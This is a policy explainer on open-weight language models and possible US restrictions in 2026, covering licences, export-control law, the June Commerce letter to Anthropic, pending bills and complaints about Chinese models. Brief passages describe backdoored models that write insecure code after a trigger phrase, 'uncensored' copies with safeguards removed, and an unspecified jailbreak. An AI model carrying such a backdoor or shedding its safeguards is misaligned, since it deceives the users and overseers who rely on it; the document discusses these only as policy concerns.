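# Open-weight language models and possible US restrictions: the policy options and how forecasters assess them

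## What open-weight models are and what could be restricted

A language model produces text, including computer code, by running a user's input through a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights, which determine how the model responds. If anyone can download and run a model's weights, the model is open-weight, whether or not its developer also publishes the training data and code. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so users can reach the model only through an app, a website, or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are closed, while the Chinese model families Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek are open-weight.

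Open-weight models became politically contested in Washington in 2026, as Chinese releases came close to the performance of the best American closed models and American companies began building products on the Chinese models. The federal government could respond in many ways, from forbidding publication to advising banks to be careful, and people call many of these a "ban". Knowing what a developer hands over when it publishes weights makes the options easier to tell apart.

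### Weights, services and "open source"

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, divides a model into its architecture (the layout of the calculations), its parameters (which include the weights) and the inference code that runs it. The weights hold what the model learned in training and are stored in ordinary files. Anyone with these files, suitable code and a powerful enough computer can run the full model. Models range from less than 1 billion to nearly 3 trillion parameters, according to *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026).

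The owner of a closed model keeps control over who can use it, as an episode in June 2026 showed. According to a report the following month in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to block non-Americans from its most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Screening every user was too complicated, so Anthropic took both models offline. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI agreed to let the government approve each customer for GPT-5.6. Nobody can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded, or control who uses them. In July, thirty-two companies and industry groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, signed a statement against premature restrictions. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), they accepted that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions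 are hard to trace or reverse. This concession is more credible because the signatories had every reason to play the point down.

Journalists and politicians often call any model with downloadable weights "open source", but the Open Source Initiative (OSI) has a stricter definition. It requires that users be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must also supply the complete code for training and running it, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases, none of which meets the data requirement. Mozilla also cites a fuller release by a Swiss public consortium, which published weights, data and training code together. The news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI, in *Open source*, lists another, a new suite of small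 models called Olmicro, which the research institute Ai2 released with its code, training logs and intermediate checkpoints.

Some licences also depart from the definition. Moonshot AI, the Beijing laboratory behind Kimi, lets anyone use, modify and redistribute Kimi K3.1 Pro, but with two conditions, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. A company that offers the model to others as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name. Amazon attached a similar revenue condition to Ergo, its first open-weight model, according to International Business Times' *Why Jeff Bezos Is Cheering as Amazon Gives Away Ergo*. OpenAI released its open-weight models under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive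 software licence, GeekWire reported.

Some critics, including the security writer Bruce Schneier, think OSI's definition is itself too generous because it lets developers withhold data that they cannot legally share. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, Schneier (2024) proposed calling such systems "open weights" instead. A statute that regulated "open-source AI" in OSI's sense would miss nearly every model that worries US policymakers. "Open-weight" is easier to apply because it depends only on whether the public can download the weights.

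### What a downloaded copy allows

With a copy of the weights, a user can run the model on hardware they choose. The developer does not see the questions or answers and cannot cut the user off. The hardware required depends on the model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b runs on a device with 16 gigabytes of memory, and gpt-oss-120b runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, according to ETCentric's *Open-Weight Models Are a First from OpenAI in AWS Catalog* (2025). Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 2.8 trillion parameters, and news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* warns that a model of this size needs very powerful machines.

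Among models of known size on Hugging Face, the main public store of open models, those with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date and those with more than 100 billion for 1%, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese article on the platform's summer report. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since one company's servers may fetch the same small file thousands of times. Still, it seems likely that most people who use the largest open models do so through a host, meaning a company that stores weights for download or runs the model for customers. A rule aimed at hosts would therefore affect the largest models more than the small ones that fit on a laptop.

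Running a model privately also makes its use hard to count. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, discusses a November report from two House committees on American dependence on Chinese models. The report's figures come from OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many different models. In August 2026, 60% of American token requests there went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese (a token is a short piece of text). The committees cautioned that such data could "drastically understate" the total, because when a company runs a model on its own machines, that use doesn't appear in OpenRouter's billing records.

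A user with the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means changing the weights by training it further. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built a proprietary coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Airbnb told the committees that closed models gave it "limited flexibility" and open-weight ones "full flexibility". Users can also change a model's safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps* reports that anyone willing to rent the computing power can download "uncensored" copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which other people have altered so that they no longer refuse requests the model was trained to refuse.

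Users may also alter the weights and redistribute them. Hugging Face counts more than 170,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen alone, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of the platform's autumn report. 华尔街见闻 reported that most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that American companies released in the first seven months of 2026 were derived from Chinese models. The companies had fine-tuned the originals, converted them to another format, adapted them to particular chips or quantised them (stored them with less precise numbers so that they fit on smaller machines). A regulator who wanted to restrict "Chinese models" would therefore have to decide whether an American company's fine-tuned Qwen is one.

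### Who releases open weights

Chinese companies led in open-weight models in late 2026. Moonshot AI put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) makes the GLM series, Alibaba makes Qwen, and DeepSeek overtook Google in August as the developer with the most requests on OpenRouter. The phone maker Xiaomi has been concentrating on larger models. The main European developer is France's Mistral. In the United States, OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models in August 2025. Dawn reported in July 2026 that Meta, once the loudest American advocate of open release, had stepped back from it, but Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, that August. Google makes the Gemma series, Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, and Nvidia has announced a new family, Nemotron 4. American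 models still trail the Chinese ones. The testing company Artificial Analysis scores Ergo at 38 on its index and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46.6.

There are fewer hosts than developers, and some companies are both. Hugging Face holds more than 3 million models. Nvidia, which develops open models and sells the chips that run them, bought Hugging Face in September for nearly $13 billion. Amazon published Ergo's weights on Hugging Face and runs the model for customers through its own cloud service, Bedrock.

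### A grid of possible restrictions

Nearly every proposal can be classified by the act it restricts and the form it takes. The act may be developing or releasing a model, getting access to it, or modifying it. The form ranges from outright prohibition to soft law, meaning guidance, warnings and similar pressure that discourages a practice without forbidding it. Procurement conditions often belong with soft law because they leave the private market legally free, but the grid below gives them their own row because, unlike warnings, they bind agencies and suppliers. The entries in the grid are examples.

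| Form | Developing or releasing | Accessing | Modifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Nobody may publish weights above a set level of capability | Hosts may not offer a named model | Nobody may uncensor a model |
| Licence | A developer needs approval before publishing | Only approved companies may obtain certain weights | Only approved laboratories may fine-tune certain models |
| Testing or reporting duty | A developer submits the model for federal tests before release | Companies disclose which foreign models they use | Anyone who publishes an altered model reports the changes |
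| Liability | A developer pays for harm that its released model helps to cause | A host pays for harm done with a model it runs | Whoever removed the safeguards pays for the misuse that follows |
| Procurement rule | Agencies buy only from developers that test before release | Agencies and contractors may not use named models | Agencies accept only unaltered copies |
| Soft law | Guidance recommends releasing in stages | A regulator warns the companies it supervises | Guidance asks hosts to label uncensored copies |

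In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on such matters, studied many of these options. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* covers prohibitions on wide distribution, export controls, licences for companies that receive weights, limits on APIs, and staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step while watching for harm. NTIA compared these restrictions with two alternatives: monitoring the field while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. The grid divides the options slightly differently. It includes requirements for companies to test or report, because these restrict companies, but excludes monitoring that the government does with its own staff. NTIA noted that testing and reporting requirements could be costly for smaller firms. The grid also excludes subsidies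 for open models.

The US government could restrict open-weight models under two existing legal powers. An export control requires a government licence to send an item abroad or, in many cases, to share it with a foreign national inside the United States. Applied to weights, it would work mainly as a licence requirement for release, because a public download link makes them available in every country at once. The Commerce Department's supply-chain rules, which let it prohibit information technology and services tied to foreign adversaries, would work mainly by prohibiting access to models with such ties.

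Who bears the burden of a restriction depends largely on which act it covers. Rules on release apply to the developer, while rules on access apply to hosts and to business users, the companies that build a model into their work or products. Rules on modification could apply to almost anyone, since a private user with one good graphics card can fine-tune a small model at home. In practice, the government would probably put pressure on the hosts that store the altered copies. The US government has little direct power over a Chinese developer that releases a model, so a measure against that model will usually affect American hosts and business users instead.

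### Four invented cases

Suppose first that the president forbids federal employees to use open-weight models at work. The government would be acting as an employer and a customer, so the measure belongs in the access column under procurement rules, even though the order is worded as a prohibition. Agencies and their staff would have to comply, as would contractors if the order extends to them. Everyone else could still download the models. Most readers would accept "ban on government use" as a fair headline, but far fewer would accept "US bans open-weight models".

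Suppose Congress requires a licence before anyone publishes weights above some size. This licence on release applies to the developer and, unless the law exempts derivatives, to anyone who publishes a fine-tuned version, including thousands of small firms and hobbyists. Whether an ordinary reader would call it a ban depends on how the licensing office handles applications. The same law is a hurdle if the office approves most applications within a month, and close to a prohibition if it refuses nearly all of them or never answers.

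In the third case, the Commerce Department orders hosts to remove one Chinese model. This prohibits access, and the obligation falls on the hosts. Of the four measures, this is the one most people would readily call a ban, and journalists already use the word this way. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report from July 2026 that the White House preferred "targeted bans" on specific models. People who already have the weights could still keep and run them, unless the order also covers possession, and foreign sites could still offer the file. The order would also have to specify whether it covers derivatives, which could number in the thousands for a popular model.

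The last case is a letter in which a banking regulator warns banks about the security of Chinese open-weight models. It is soft law on access and falls on business users. An ordinary reader would not call it a ban, since it prohibits nothing, but a bank's compliance department might treat it as one because the regulator also inspects the bank. Dean W. Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted such a policy in remarks quoted in The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, saying the government need only create "enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off". His remark is not evidence that banks would actually drop the models.

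People who disagree about what counts as a ban are often disagreeing about whether to judge a measure by its legal text or by its effects. The warning to banks may not legally forbid anything, but a start-up that loses its banking customers as a result may still consider it a ban. People may also disagree about scope, since removing a single model is a complete ban on that model but barely affects open weights in general. Accounts from 2026 show both problems. In July, The Decoder wrote of measures that "could amount to an effective ban". Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, wrote in its September edition that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". A month later, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) described restriction through procurement bans and technical defences instead of a blanket ban. All three can be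 right because they refer to different measures. Anyone who writes a forecasting question on the subject has to choose among these meanings in the resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether the answer is yes or no. A forecaster who skips those criteria may end up estimating the chance of the wrong event.

### The position in December 2026

As of 4 December 2026, there is no public sign of a general federal prohibition on releasing, downloading or modifying open-weight models. By mid-October, according to Zhou, the government had not added any Chinese open-weight developers to the Entity List over allegations of large-scale distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), although some observers had expected it to. The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties subject to special export restrictions. Moonshot and Amazon have since published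 large models on an American-owned platform. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* reported in late November that the White House professes strong support for open weights. In August the White House told developers that it would leave open-weight models out of its voluntary safety tests, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Chinese models face particular pressure. Officials are considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of them, and two House committee chairs want to bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models.

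## Limits on developing and releasing open-weight models

As of early December 2026, no general federal rule appears to require an American developer to notify the government or get its permission before publishing a model's weights. The government still has some power to act, as its June order to Anthropic showed. Possible limits on release range from paperwork requirements to a ban, and the main legal question is how far an agency could go without a new law from Congress.

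### From reporting to prohibition

The mildest option is to require developers to tell the government when they are training or about to publish a powerful model, and to describe the tests they have run. The requirement usually applies to models trained with more than a set number of calculations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set this threshold at 10²⁶ and relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from industry. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A president could use the Act this way again if Congress keeps renewing its temporary provisions, although companies might argue in court that it does not cover routine oversight of commercial software.

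A duty to test burdens the developer more, because it has to run prescribed tests or hand over a finished model and wait. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, already evaluates Chinese open-weight models once they are public. But no agency appears to have a general power to demand tests before release, so a compulsory programme would need legislation from Congress. Testing also does little about open weights unless somebody can act on a bad result before publication, and a testing duty that gives an official that power is in effect a licensing requirement.

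In a staged release, the developer would first offer the model on its own servers. One commenter, Anthony Barrett, told NTIA in 2024 that developers should withhold the weights until the hosted model had run long enough without substantial harm. A developer can reverse every stage except the publication of weights, so for open models the value of a staged release depends entirely on the testing done before that step.

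OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 shows that a company may stage a release without any legal duty to do so. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the launch began on 26 June under pressure from the administration. OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default, and officials cleared a broad launch by 8 July. An agency can ask a company to stage a release, and the company may agree because it fears something worse, but only Congress could make staging a general obligation.

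Liability rules let developers publish model weights but make them pay if the release helps to cause harm. Injured people can already sue for negligence under state law, but they have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. That is difficult when a stranger downloaded the weights, removed the safeguards and committed a crime. Congress could make such suits easier by defining developers' duty of care or by holding them liable regardless of fault. It could also give developers of open models immunity. A federal agency could not create a general right to sue on its own.

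A licence to publish would require the developer to apply, supply its test results and wait for an official's approval before releasing the weights. The Commerce Department already licenses exports, and export licensing is the only route by which an agency might attempt this without a new statute. A purely domestic licence would need legislation from Congress. Under the "major questions doctrine", courts expect an agency to show clear authorisation from Congress before it claims a power of great economic or political significance, and control over every large open release would probably count as such a power. Licensing would also face free-speech objections. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but that any licensing scheme should include free-speech protections regardless.

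Under a ban above a threshold, unlike a licence, a developer cannot win approval by passing tests. NTIA's *Recommendations* distinguish a complete ban, which would cover both the weights and access through an API, from a narrower one that would let the public use the model on someone else's servers but not download it. The narrower ban would not affect closed developers' business. An agency that imposed either ban alone would face all the objections to a licence and have fewer arguments in its defence. Whether a ban on American releases would reduce danger is disputed, since Chinese developers could keep publishing their models.

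All these measures except liability need a threshold, and the two obvious choices, training compute and capability, both have problems. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and an official can check the figure, but compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. NTIA pointed out that Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks, though only the larger model met the size condition in Biden's order. Some biological design tools have only hundreds of millions of parameters. A capability threshold would address the actual danger, but somebody has to choose the tests, and a model's score may rise after release as other people fine-tune it. NTIA recommended using numerical measures to select models for closer scrutiny, then considering their tested capabilities, training data and likely uses.

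### Why NTIA advised monitoring in 2024

NTIA published its study in July 2024, when the best open models were much weaker than they are now. According to the agency, restrictions might keep a model trained on biological data away from people trying to make weapons, and might stop rival countries from building on American work. Restrictions would also hamper outside safety research and could drive investment and talent abroad. If other countries capable of building such models did not restrict them too, the danger would remain.

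A hands-off policy would burden developers least, but officials would learn little about risks as they emerged. Monitoring would give officials time to hire staff and gather evidence, at considerable public expense.

NTIA chose monitoring because it found too little evidence on marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people could already do with closed models, other open models and existing tools. The evidence did not justify restrictions at that time or rule them out for the future. NTIA also worried that a prohibition would cut off the research needed to judge whether restrictions were warranted, and it conceded that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them.

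The recommended scheme had three steps:

1. **Collect evidence.** For each risk, officials would choose indicators, set a threshold for each indicator and list possible responses. Closed models would serve as an early warning, because open models tend to acquire the same abilities later.
2. **Compare the evidence with the thresholds.** Officials would also track what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it.
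3. **Act** where the marginal risk substantially outweighed the benefit. The response might be a licence before release or an order that hosting platforms keep restricted weights off their sites. It might also lie elsewhere, for example in controls on the physical materials that a weapon requires.

NTIA noted that it may be impossible to remove a capability from circulation once it appears in an open model. Officials therefore have to set their thresholds in advance and act before a model that would cross them is released.

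Recent evaluations give a rough idea of how long policymakers have to act before open-weight models match a new frontier model. CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, and in July it judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. Six to eight months might be enough for an agency that already has thresholds and legal powers, but it is very little time if Congress has to write the law first. A threshold in American law also would not bind DeepSeek or Z.ai, which are both Chinese developers.

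### How export controls work, and why publication escapes them

NTIA mentioned export law as one existing power that might support restrictions, but did not examine whether it would. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and sets out the detailed rules in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Whether a company needs a licence depends on several questions, which a lawyer would take in roughly this order.

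The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) can restrict a model only if it is "subject to the EAR". The regulations cover commodities, software and technology, and they define "technology" narrowly as information required to develop, produce or use some other item.

BIS lists sensitive items under Export Control Classification Numbers (ECCNs), and an item's entry and destination together determine whether the exporter needs a licence. An unlisted item may still need one because of who will use it or for what purpose. BIS can impose such a requirement on a single company through a private "is-informed" letter.

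Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, which lawyers call a deemed export. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration generally exempted emerging technologies from the deemed-export rule because of the rule's effect on domestic business. American laboratories employ many foreign researchers, and a strict version of the rule could stop a company from letting those employees work on its own model.

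The EAR usually doesn't cover open weights. Section 734.7 treats unclassified technology and software as "published" once they are available to the public without restrictions on further distribution, and posting them on a public website is enough. With a few exceptions, published material is not subject to the EAR. This exclusion gives stronger protection than an exemption from licensing. BIS can withdraw an exemption without changing the rest of its system, but it can't apply its end-use rules or is-informed letters to items that aren't subject to the EAR. It is therefore very hard to use the EAR to restrict weights that anyone can download from Hugging Face. Weights that a developer sends only to approved applicants get much less protection, because the exclusion depends on unrestricted distribution.

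The exclusion is a regulation, so Commerce could amend it. It has already made exceptions for some published encryption software and some files for making guns on computer-controlled machines, which remain subject to the EAR even when they are online. It could make a similar exception for weights above some threshold, although that would invite a challenge in court.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

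In the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote its first control on model weights. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, created an export control classification, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced closed models. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that developers would need a licence to send these weights to any country if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations, and that BIS would review applications with a presumption of denial. An exception was available to companies headquartered in eighteen low-risk places, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. The rule also applied to some foreign models, because it covered weights trained anywhere in facilities built around American AI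 chips.

Open-weight models needed no licence. BIS described this as its "general practice" and referred to NTIA's study. It also added no restriction on using a model through an app or an API, because it was concerned with where copies of the weights were stored. A foreigner could therefore keep using a closed American model and download an open one of any size, but the closed model's developer could not store a copy in most countries without permission. This makes more sense as a measure against theft than as a way to keep dangerous capabilities from rivals, since nobody needs to steal weights that are free to download.

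The Diffusion Rule never took practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. National Law Review pointed out in July 2026 that the text was still in the regulations, although many people had called the announcement a rescission, and that Commerce could revive the rule without notice. A new rule on advanced chips, effective 19 November 2026, rescinded the Diffusion Rule and deleted ECCN 4E091, along with the provision on foreign-trained weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). An American developer that wants to publish weights in December 2026 therefore faces no control entry written specifically for model weights.

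### The June 2026 letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Commerce had meanwhile found a faster method. Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then told officials that an Amazon researcher had found a jailbreak, a way of wording prompts so that a model does what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Officials feared that attackers could use it to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the same technique affected models that had been on the market for months (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*).

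On Friday, 12 June, Commerce sent Anthropic an is-informed letter signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever that person was, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not screen its users in time, so it switched both models off. Commerce never published the letter in the Federal Register.

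The law firm Mayer Brown set out Commerce's legal grounds in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. Commerce cited two powers:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

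Mayer Brown found both hard to fit to the facts. BIS had never before treated a model itself as a controlled item, and it did not say which other item the model was supposedly necessary to develop, produce or use. The military-intelligence provision concerns particular countries, while the letter covered foreigners from every country.

Commerce also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. BIS had advised the opposite in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website. A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought BIS did not have it. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's statutory authority.

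Commerce partly reversed itself before any court ruled. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The letter did not cover Fable 5, which returned on 1 July with additional safeguards. In mid-July Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American institutions.

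### Could Commerce stop an American developer from publishing weights?

Suppose Commerce sends the same kind of letter to an American company that is about to publish a powerful model. Even if the letter didn't mention publication, requiring a licence before the company shares the weights with any foreign person would stop it from putting them on a public website without one.

Commerce would have a stronger case in one respect than it did in June. Publication transfers the weights themselves, so officials would not have to argue that using a distant server is an export. BIS also treated closed weights as controllable in the 2025 rule. The security concern would be greater too, because Anthropic could repair its safeguards and switch the model back on, but a company could not do this once it had published the weights.

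The developer's best reply would be the exclusion for published information. The weights may be subject to the EAR while they are unpublished, but not once the company posts them. The developer would argue that posting therefore needs no licence, and could cite BIS's statement of its general practice in 2025. Commerce would have to argue that its letter applies to the last unpublished copy, and that a company cannot avoid a licence requirement by releasing the item to everyone at once. The developer appears to have the better reading of the current rules. But officials can depart from a general practice more easily than from a regulation, and they could try to amend the exclusion.

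Commerce has also shown that it is willing to test the limits of its authority. The November rule on chips restricts the sale of remote computing power, which BIS used to treat as outside its rules. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law to restrict such sales, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A ruling for Legion LegalTech would make such moves riskier. Mayer Brown also suggested a more orderly course, in which BIS would publish technical criteria in a temporary category for newly controlled items, so that developers would know in advance which models concerned the government. Such a listing would still not override the exclusion for published material.

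So a letter could probably delay an American release for some weeks, partly because many companies would comply while their lawyers argued. A lasting ban by letter looks much less likely to survive in court. Officials would also have to know about the release beforehand, and a letter would do little about Chinese models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reaches the compatible conclusion that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

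### The executive order and the unpublished tests

On 2 June, ten days before the Anthropic letter, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary cooperation between the government and the developers of the most capable models. Companies could submit new models for federal review. The order stated that nothing in the relevant section authorised compulsory licensing or preclearance for new models, including for their publication or release. This offers developers of open weights only limited reassurance, because it does not remove powers that Commerce already has under other laws. Commerce used those powers later that month.

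Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the result is effectively a licence. He cites the events from the Anthropic letter to OpenAI's limited launch, and press reports that treated the wider launch of GPT-5.6 as something the administration had permitted. The administration finished its testing framework in early August and declined to publish it. Conner worries that officials could favour some companies and punish others in secret and without court oversight.

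His description fits the two companies fairly well, but it is less clear that there is a licensing system. Licensing normally involves an application, a standard and a decision, and the public record contains only particular interventions. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* called the approach a "shadow AI policy", made case by case without clear rules. Under either description, a developer of open weights cannot look up a threshold and stay below it.

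The White House told American AI companies about the exemption for open-weight models at a closed meeting on 4 August, but whose models are exempt is less clear. The most direct account is a Bloomberg report, carried by The Straits Times, that cites unnamed people familiar with the decision. It first describes the exempt models as those of Chinese rivals, but later refers to open-weight models in general. The report also calls the exemption a setback for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants compulsory reviews of both open and closed models.

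The best-supported reading is that officials exempted Chinese open-weight models and that Bloomberg understood the exemption to cover American ones as well. OpenAI and Google, which were expected to attend that same day, compete with Chinese models and would have had good reason to ask about them. Bloomberg's report does not support the claim that the exemption would lapse if open models became more dangerous, and it does not describe a promise to keep the exemption. The White House can change a voluntary programme at any time, and outsiders might not learn of a change because they have never seen the document. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the programme covered among the things the public did not know.

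The exemption relieves open developers only of a voluntary request, so its direct effect is small. A Chinese company could have ignored the request anyway. The exemption may still matter because American closed developers now face reviews that their open competitors avoid. Officials also lose a regular source of advance notice about American open releases, which they would need if they wanted to stop one.

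Some opponents of a ban do not support the exemption. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. The administration has leaned against such requirements. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in August that a formal regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours of completing its own process. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed an independent regulator in which companies would have a large say, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry body that supervises American stockbrokers. That body's authority comes from a federal statute, so an AI version with binding powers would probably need one too.

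### Bills on testing and licensing

A statute could give an agency powers that it now lacks or can claim only by reading existing law broadly. The best-known proposal is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. As introduced, it would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers could not deploy such a system unless they complied with the programme, and violations would carry fines of at least $1 million a day. Posting weights for download is deployment on any ordinary reading, so the bill would apply to open developers too. On the scale of options above, the bill is a compulsory test, enforced by a ban on deployment without compliance. It would become a licence if officials could block a release because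 of the results.

By August 2026, Congress had still not given the executive branch explicit authority over the release of frontier models, according to the Center for American Progress. The think tank described two newer bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of the problems it had raised. It proposes letting the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. It wants the same safeguards to apply to restrictions on open-weight models, whichever legal power the government uses.

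The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any of these bills not enacted by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

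## Limits on access to open-weight models

Almost every American proposal to limit access to open-weight models concerns Chinese ones, for two reasons. First, US officials have little direct power over a laboratory in Beijing, so they must act on the American hosts and users of its models instead. Second, the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, observed in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

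The White House's unpublished testing framework does not settle whether the government will limit access to open-weight models. Axios reported that it explicitly disclaims any restriction on open models after their release. Joseph Hoefer, of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said restrictions on the use of Chinese models were "an access and procurement fight" that officials were negotiating separately.

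### Five complaints about Chinese models

Supporters of restrictions give several reasons, and a measure that answers one complaint may do nothing about another.

Some people fear that open-weight models contain hidden flaws. A developer could train a model to behave normally until it meets a certain phrase and then write insecure code, and nobody could find this by reading the weights. The Department of Homeland Security raised the possibility of malware when it barred DeepSeek from civilian agencies, but according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), the research it cited had found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. The app sends prompts to servers in China, whereas a copy of the weights on an American server does so only if the software around it is set up to. Evidence of flaws in the weights themselves is weaker. The security company CrowdStrike reported in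 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code more often when a prompt mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China, but it did not show that anyone intended this.

A second complaint is about censorship and propaganda. Chinese rules require public AI services to conform to official ideology, and Chinese models often avoid or slant topics such as Taiwan. A user with the weights can remove some of this with further training, as the American company Perplexity tried to do with DeepSeek-R1. A ban on this ground would also be the most vulnerable to a free-speech challenge, because it would be based on the models' content.

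Complaints about distillation concern how a model was made. Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology adviser, wrote in an April memo that distillation let foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of the practice. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) put the amount taken since 2024 in the billions of tokens. The agencies wrote that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, CyberScoop reported. The agencies' support makes the accusation harder to dismiss as commercial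 rivalry. But limiting which models Americans may run would punish the copying only indirectly. Distillation is also hard to detect. Chan said in PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* that separating it from legitimate requests would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack".

Another complaint about a model's origins is that it was trained on smuggled chips. American export controls keep the most advanced chips from Chinese buyers, and officials suspect that some laboratories train on chips obtained illegally. The government has mostly pursued the suppliers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 23 November Commerce added Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company accused of helping restricted chips reach China, and six other companies to the Entity List. The listing does not affect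 models already trained on such chips. The closest legal link between smuggled chips and the models trained on them was the 2025 control on foreign-trained weights, which Commerce deleted in November.

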